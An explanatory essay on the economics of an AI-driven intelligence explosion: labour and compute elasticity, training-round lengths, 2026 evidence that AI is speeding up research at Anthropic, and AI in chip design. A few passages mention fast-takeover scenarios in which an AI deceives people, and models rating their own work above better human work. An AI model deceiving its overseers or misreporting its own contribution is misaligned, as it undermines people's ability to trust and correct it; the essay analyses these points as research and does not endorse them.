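Davidson argued that AI researchers could learn more from smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some support. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

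These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later large-scale testing, so the true totals were higher. The computation used to develop new methods also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. But training compute grew faster, so experiments became smaller relative to the models they helped improve.

Like Gundlach and colleagues, Josephson (2025) worries in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that small tests can miss the most valuable algorithms. For example, researchers introduced multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, in 2019. They tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson also thinks that leading companies' "small" experiments may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers had a few years ago.

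The transformer's history supports both sides. Its inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight graphics chips, so finding it took very little compute, but most of its advantage appeared only at larger scale. AI researchers with fixed hardware might therefore find many promising ideas in small tests but still have to wait for a few large runs to learn which are worth using.

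If labour were abundant, AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by planning every run carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and rewriting slow code. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their level of the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

That is a guess about the existing range of talent, but it suggests that better judgement helps a lot even when chips are scarce.

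On this basis, Davidson considers it implausible that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and thinks that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, software progress could reach at most 32 times its present pace. But he assumes that labour and compute now contribute equally. If compute contributes two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the same σ gives a maximum of about 7.6 times.

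Davidson's most important reply is that experiments need less computation as algorithms improve. If training a model of a given ability takes half the computation, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Forethought makes the same point about past progress. The number of experiments would then grow along with AI labour, so neither would limit the other, and Ho and Whitfill's reason for dividing *r* by three would no longer apply.

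This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers need to test ideas at close to the full size of the latest model, better algorithms don't help, because the company will use them to train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The number of full-size experiments then stays fixed until the company has more chips.

Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, reducing the number of full-size experiments the world could run. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on full-size experiments alone, but weaker evidence that experiments can keep shrinking relative to the largest models, since the absolute amount of compute used for experiments kept growing.

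Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends heavily on the exact value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Forethought estimates that software has to improve six times as fast as it has recently to deliver three years of AI progress in one. If labour and compute contribute equally, a hundredfold increase in AI labour is just enough to reach that speed when σ is 0.83, but no increase is enough when σ is 0.71. Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

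## The time each round of improvement takes

The growth equations in the last two sections assume that every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, when AI researchers find a better algorithm, it doesn't make them more productive until the company has built it into the systems they run on, which may mean training a new model. Ord calls the time between one improved system and the next the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics.

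He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound gets louder each round. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, a round takes about a tenth of a second. The volume then rises in steps that are often too short to hear, and a continuous equation describes the rise well enough. Rounds of AI research can last months, and continuous equations can be misleading when the delays are that long.

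### When progress can become infinite

In the usual continuous equations, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity by some finite date. Ord proves that when progress comes in rounds, this can happen only if the rounds' lengths shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. The total gain must also grow without limit, but the gains don't have to increase from one round to the next.

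Ord gives a simplified version of Solomonoff's argument. Suppose AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and run on those computers themselves. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so after four years the speed has doubled infinitely many times.

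In his own calculation, Solomonoff assumed that human researchers halve the cost of computing every four years, and that artificial researchers join them gradually as people buy more machines. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, his equations gave an infinite result in under five years. With a tenth of that spending, this took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, more than 21. He thought the infinite result meant that the equations would stop being valid as that date approached. For the 11-year case, he actually predicted that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold.

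Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time even if computers don't double in speed every round. The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the slowest improvement that would still lead to infinity. In terms of rounds, suppose the first takes a year and the *n*th generation of computers is *n* times as fast as the first. The rounds then last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on. Their total length has no limit, but it grows very slowly. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14. If the *n*th generation is instead *n*² times as fast, the rounds last 1, ¼, ⅑ and 1/16 of a year, and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 20 months.

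In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) later located the border between these cases more precisely. He found growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, as in Ord's *A* log *A* equation.

Whether a process reaches infinity in a finite time is a poor guide to how fast it is in practice. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> units of time and adds 1/*n* to capability. If the unit is a year and capability starts at 1, the first thousand rounds take about seven years and raise capability to only 8.5, although the process reaches infinity after about a century.

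### Rounds that never get shorter

Suppose that every round takes three months, however good the AI becomes, and that each round squares its capability. Starting from 2, capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 at the end of the first year. After two years it is a number with 78 digits. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date.

Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and no real software could keep it up, because within 18 months it would use up the 12 orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought thinks software has left. But the example shows that an intelligence explosion is still possible even if a singularity is ruled out.

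Generation time, the length of each round of improvement, is different from doubling time. If each round takes three months and capability doubles once in the first round, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, the average doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days while the generation time stays the same. Someone who tracked only the doubling time would see it halve repeatedly, as in Solomonoff's example. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

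He thinks the most likely outcome is that rounds get shorter for a while and then settle at a minimum length. If each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth speeds up while the rounds are shrinking, then becomes exponential at a much higher rate, and levels off as the software approaches its limits.

For example, suppose each round doubles capability and takes human researchers a year. AI then shortens the rounds to six months, then three, and eventually one, where they stay. Progress stops accelerating at that point, but capability now doubles 12 times a year, which multiplies it by about 4,000. Until the software nears its limits, each year brings 12 years of progress at the old rate, which is easily an intelligence explosion in the sense used here.

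### How long software rounds take

The quickest way to improve an AI system is to change the software around the model, such as its instructions, its tools or the way it divides up a task. Ord estimates that the shortest rounds of this kind take seconds. Forethought cites an analysis which found that single improvements made after pretraining, including this kind, often raised performance on particular types of task as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. But Ord expects a model that keeps redesigning its own tools to run out of useful changes soon unless the model itself improves.

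Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, takes longer. In early 2025 it still took far less time than pretraining, though Forethought noted signs that it was becoming longer and more important for new abilities.

AI agents can already do some of the research for a new training method in days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts by 18 leading models to find a more efficient way of training a small language model. The best result came from Anthropic's Fable 5, which worked for almost nine days and closed 82% of the gap between the starting method and the human record. It covered about half of that distance on the first day. This is only part of a round of improvement, because the agents' findings were not used to improve the agents. For that, a company would have to train their successor with the better pretraining method.

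Full retraining is the slowest of the software rounds. These are Epoch AI's figures for some of the largest models:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
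| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Grok 3 took slightly less time to train than GPT-4, even though it used about 17 times as much computation, because xAI used far more computing power at once. In a software intelligence explosion, a company can't shorten its training runs this way, since it has no new chips.

Epoch AI found that, across a wider set of leading language models, training time has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach roughly nine months. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later and use improved algorithms and chips.

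Training also takes up only part of each round. In early 2025, when a training run took about three months, leading developers typically released a new top model only every one to two years. Faster research could shorten the rest of that time considerably before training became the main delay.

Recent gains from pretraining have been unusually fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. The figures measure how badly each model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's code before post-training. On a logarithmic scale, this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More frequent rounds of improvement or a larger gain from each one could explain the change, but the trend doesn't show which.

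### Shorter training runs

It seems that progress can keep accelerating only if training runs get shorter, instead of taking, say, three months for every new generation. Forethought argues that a company can shorten them by using part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. For example, if a run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times more efficient, the company could use a factor of three to cut the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make the new model more capable.

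If the company does this every time, the lengths of the runs form a series like Solomonoff's. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 25% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. With 10% reductions, the limit is 20 months.

A company would also have good reason to choose shorter training runs. Epoch AI's nine-month limit assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. This is a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year, and the longest worthwhile run is 1 divided by that rate, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about a month, because a model that took longer would be out of date before it was finished.

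Shorter training runs mean less progress per round. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates how much this slows acceleration. Suppose that without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

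The extra doubling matters most when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two. In the middle case of Forethought's later simulation, doubling the pace takes 20 doublings of software, so one more would make little difference.

This argument assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter as AI gradually took over more of the research. If full automation comes suddenly, the first runs will still be long. Forethought modelled this case in a spreadsheet, assuming that AI has just taken over all the research and that algorithms initially double in efficiency about once a month. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinity, which here just marks the end of the explosion.

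| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly doubles the length of the explosion when the first run takes 30 days and triples it when the first run takes 100. Forethought considers the bottom row very extreme and, in what it calls a rough research note, concludes that an explosion starting with three-month runs would probably last more than ten months. The spreadsheet assumes the company can keep training the same model. If each new model had to be trained from scratch, the delay could be longer. The spreadsheet also leaves out gains that need no retraining, such as better tools and more efficient ways of running a finished model, which could make the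 explosion faster.

### Where shorter runs stop helping

Halving the computation halves the training time only if the chips can split the smaller job as efficiently as the larger one. Training steps have to happen in order because each starts from the model the last one produced. As the work in each step shrinks, the chips spend more of their time exchanging results and waiting for one another. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more than it estimates if training can't be spread across the chips well enough.

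Some parts of training also take just as long with a more efficient algorithm. If a model learns by doing tasks that involve a week-long experiment, each attempt takes at least a week. The need for better data is another constraint. In its 2026 article on data, Forethought points out that developers now get much of their best material from people, including expert demonstrations and software for models to copy. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce higher-quality data than any that exists, and shortening training runs won't remove that work.

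Ord considers it very unlikely that the time per round could shrink to zero, but nobody has good evidence on how short rounds could get. Even a minimum of a few months would matter for takeover scenarios. In *AI 2027*, 13 months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, enough for just under four consecutive 100-day training runs. More than a century's worth of human research would have to go into those few models, unless the runs became much shorter or most of the gains came from improvements that need no retraining. A takeoff lasting days, as in Bostrom's fast case, would have to happen almost entirely without full retraining as companies now do it.

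## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

By late 2026, AI was already doing much of the research at the leading companies, so there is now some evidence on how much faster this makes progress. The published figures are easy to misread because they measure four different things:

- **Share of work automated:** how much of the research work AI does.
- **Time saved per task:** how much sooner a task is finished with AI than without it.
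- **Speed-up of research output:** how much faster a company finds improvements to its software.
- **Speed-up of AI progress:** how much faster its models get better.

Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks and takes 100 days. AI takes over the 90 shortest tasks, which used to take 50 days in total, and does them ten times as fast, in 5 days. People still need 50 days for the other ten, so the project now takes 55 days and the research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

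The researchers also need chips for their experiments, and AI has not increased the number they have. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally, a 1.8-fold increase in labour multiplies research output by the square root of 1.8, or about 1.35. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress and the other half comes from training compute that grows at its usual rate, the models improve only 1.17 times as fast.

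| Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 90% |
| Time saved on each automated task | 90% |
| Speed-up of research output | 1.35 times |
| Speed-up of AI progress | 1.17 times |

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways for outsiders to track how much AI is building its own successors. One is an index of the share of the company's research and development done by its model, Claude. ITHome's *Anthropic: Claude Now Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

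"Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervised. It is the second-highest level on Epoch AI's six-level scale. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, but none of it reached the top level, where AI works without human involvement.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The index therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. Even if the ratings are right, they don't measure how much faster the work gets done.

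The rise is still very steep, and some people have extrapolated it to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks this misreads the chart. He expects people to hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He says many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but deliver software only moderately faster.

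### How much time AI saves

The best design for measuring time savings is a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

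That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but programmers had become less willing to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the follow-up was missing many of the tasks AI would have helped with most, and probably many of the keenest AI users, so its estimate of the speedup was likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

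Surveys are easier to run and give higher figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In April, Anthropic's researchers reported roughly fourfold gains from Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the results of little use as evidence of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

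Records of output avoid the problem of self-reports but can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what this implies if other work is a strict bottleneck, meaning that every project still needs the same amount of it. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, for example, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before, perhaps to test many more ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his analysis.

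### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power, staff and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

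METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is a large change, but well short of making years of progress in months.

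Unreleased models matter to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos was released, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that harder to believe.

The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

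METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. A new training method can also speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI found that capabilities improved two to three times faster among models trained to reason at length than among other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before Anthropic had any models of this kind, so part of the measured acceleration may come from the earlier switch to this kind of training.

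Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors. METR also cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of a doubling is therefore a judgement by outsiders with unusual access, supported by one public trend that could also fit a smaller speed-up.

METR's separate work on time horizons also suggests that progress is rapid, but not that its pace has doubled. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months. Tadepalli's estimate for the period since 2023 was a doubling every 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The newer rate is only about 1.2 times as fast, though the two estimates cover different tasks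 and overlapping periods.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, derives this by working backward through the opening example. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute is still growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra estimates that AI has made algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about the size of the overall speed-up and how much of it comes from AI. If labour and experiment compute are about equally important to research, researchers must be working faster by the square of that,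 or 4 to 9 times.

Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra's estimate for the present is about tenfold, and staff at Anthropic informally reported about 12-fold from the company's internal models.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. This would help much more than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. But the calculation assumes that a doubling in test scores means a doubling in the growth of effective compute. If companies have got better at training models for the kinds of tasks in the index, the researchers' speed-up could be much smaller.

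If AI has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, that is also evidence against the tightest limits that experiment compute could place on research. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute were 0.5, and both contributed equally, more labour alone could at most double research output. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

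### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In Cotra's paraphrase, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the twofold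 threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The amended statement is therefore partly a forecast by a company with access to all the evidence, and it doesn't independently confirm METR's doubling.

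### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A company could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is:

*r* × *x* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the returns to software research. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index and means that a model gains about 4.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. The unknown is *x*, the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index.

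The condition holds if *x* is above about 15%. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency and the next model scores 4.5 points more. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research effort roughly doubles. With an *r* of 1, the next doubling then takes the same time as the last. If each point adds more than 15%, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

One point is a modest step, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported came entirely from those 16 points, each point added about 9%, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

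Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs more than labour. If labour contributes half, making researchers four times as productive only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4% to that effort.

So the feedback seems too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but this result depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, instead of threefold, *r* rises to about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before, *r* may be below 1 and the required gain above 15%.

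The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. Staff reported speed-ups that rose from fourfold to 12-fold. If that rise took fewer than about seven points, each point added more than 15% to labour productivity on average. Both speed-ups are self-reported, and the effect on research as a whole would be smaller, but the calculation shows how quickly the answer could change.

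METR's doubling is consistent with the 9%. A feedback loop at 60% of the required strength (9% out of 15%) still amplifies progress. One improvement leads to another 60% as large, then others 36% and 22% as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. Progress could therefore become much faster for a while, or stay faster for as long as companies kept adding chips and staff, but it couldn't keep accelerating on its own.

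### Narrow and broad capabilities

The calculation treats AI capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy.

The loop can keep going even if only narrow capabilities improve. AI might become superhuman at finding more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms might make it better at finding more, while its ability to run a business or choose a new direction for research improved slowly. This could happen if broad skills depended on data that better algorithms didn't supply. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and much of mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

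METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it is mainly evidence about narrow capabilities. In most fast takeover scenarios, the AI must also deceive people, make plans in unfamiliar situations and eventually run factories. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, since it could include hacking, where success is fairly easy to check. It might also broaden if AI discovered a way for models to learn new skills from very little data.

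Even the narrow loop may stall if AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total computation falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further work on the same process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

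### The sceptics' case

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks that real research is much harder than AI tests suggest, that impressive gains on those tests bring sharply diminishing benefits, and that companies may need ever better AI just to keep their present pace.

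Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than the 9% figure, which would put the loop at more than half of the required strength. The gap between the two estimates is no bigger than the disagreement over how much AI helps researchers. If the gain over the same 16 points was not fourfold but 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey, each point added only 2–4%, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

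Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's November assessment has weakened that claim. His argument that AI must keep improving to maintain the pace of research is stronger, and Cotra makes it too. They disagree about whether AI will improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* raises a related objection, that a company gets more repetition and wasted effort as it puts more AI agents and computing power into a problem. Growth models already include this effect, and also that new ideas get harder to find, so the objection doesn't rule out an explosion by itself. But it is a reason to expect a lower *r*.

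For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about an automation index in which Claude rates its own role.

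OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard when graded by hand, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models score about the same on the capabilities index. A point on the index may therefore correspond to very different amounts of research depending on the model, which is a problem for any calculation that gives each point a fixed value.

A model that falls short of an employee can still save that employee a lot of time, so these results are compatible with a large speed-up. They fit less well with the idea that AI is about to run research without people. Epoch AI's work also differs from training models, where an experiment often gives a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025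 models.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put his median date for full automation at 2040. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Recent forecasts of acceleration have tended to be too low. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026.

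## How chips are designed and what AI has shortened

If AI research runs short of computing power, AI could help by designing better chips. Chip design is the first part of the chip technology loop, and it should be the easiest part to speed up because chip designers do nearly all their work on computers. Their work ends at tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory.

Designing an advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months and often longer, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. Tom's Hardware gives the same range for an ASIC, a chip built for one kind of work, designed from scratch. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. These are rules of thumb from the trade press, since chip companies rarely publish their schedules. The figures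 may differ because some writers count from an earlier stage of the work.

### From specification to tape-out

Engineers begin with the **architecture**, deciding how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, and how data will move between them. Simulators estimate how fast a proposed chip would run typical programs, and can be very accurate. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI's simulator for its first chip comes within 5% of the real hardware. But engineers still have to guess which programs people will want to run in two years, and a wrong guess may not become obvious until the chip is in use.

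Next, engineers write the **hardware description code**, known as RTL (register-transfer level). It specifies which values the circuit stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. For example, one line might set register C to the sum of registers A and B at every tick. Software catches badly formed code immediately, but checking whether the code does what the architects intended takes much more work.

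That work is **functional verification**. Engineers simulate the circuit, feed it test inputs and compare the results with those of a simpler reference program. They can't test every input, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible input pairs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Mathematical proof can cover every case for a small circuit like this, but it becomes much harder for a whole chip, whose behaviour also depends on what it has stored. After fixing a bug, engineers rerun earlier tests in case the fix broke something else.

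In **physical layout**, software turns the code into a network of logic gates, and engineers use other software to place the gates on the chip and wire them together. Every signal has to arrive before the next clock tick. If one is too slow, the engineers may have to move parts of the chip, or split an operation into two steps in the code and verify the code again.

The final checks confirm that the layout matches the intended circuit, that its timing works across a range of temperatures and voltages, and that it meets the factory's rules, such as the minimum gap between wires. Software runs these checks automatically, using the factory's models of its manufacturing process.

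Huxiu's *The New Closed Loop of RSI* (2026), an investor's survey of the industry, cites interviews with experts who put RTL and functional verification at 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. That leaves 10 to 12 months for the other stages. The table divides those months only roughly, because the stages overlap.

| Stage | Rough time | How engineers find mistakes | Can software check the result? |
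|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A few months | Simulated performance, or poor results in use | Partly. It can estimate speed but not future demand |
| RTL and functional verification | 12–14 months | Tests, comparison with a reference program, proofs | Yes for each test, but the tests can't cover every case |
| Physical layout | Several months | Analysis of timing, power and wiring | Yes, but a full analysis can take days |
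| Final checks | Weeks | Automatic rule and timing checks | Yes, as far as the factory's models are accurate |

### AlphaChip and its critics

The best-known use of AI in chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which handles one step of physical layout. It places macros, the large ready-made components of a chip, such as blocks of memory. AlphaChip learns by trial and error. It puts macros on a grid one at a time, another program fills in the small components, and AlphaChip then gets a score based on estimated wire length, density and congestion. Because the score comes only after the layout is complete, AlphaChip needs a great many attempts to learn, as *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out. Google therefore first trains it on parts of earlier chips, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

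*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared Google's method with layouts that a production team had refined over several weeks. The version published in *Nature* in 2021 reported that the method, AlphaChip, matched or beat human layouts in under six hours. Even if that is right, it saves a few weeks each time a team redoes this step, in a project that can take up to two years.

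*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) disputes that AlphaChip is better than older methods. In its main comparison, AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that starts with some arrangement and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. Simulated annealing keeps changes that improve the score and, especially early on, some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

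Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who led the AlphaChip project, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the first version of these tests was unfair. They said the critics had given AlphaChip no practice beforehand, stopped its training too early and used too little computing power, with 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512. On one processor design, AlphaChip took 48 hours without practice to approach the quality it reached in six with practice. The test chips also used older manufacturing technology than Google's.

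Goldie and colleagues cited a blind test inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. They said the tools' licences prohibit public comparisons. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its own AI chip, the TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that.

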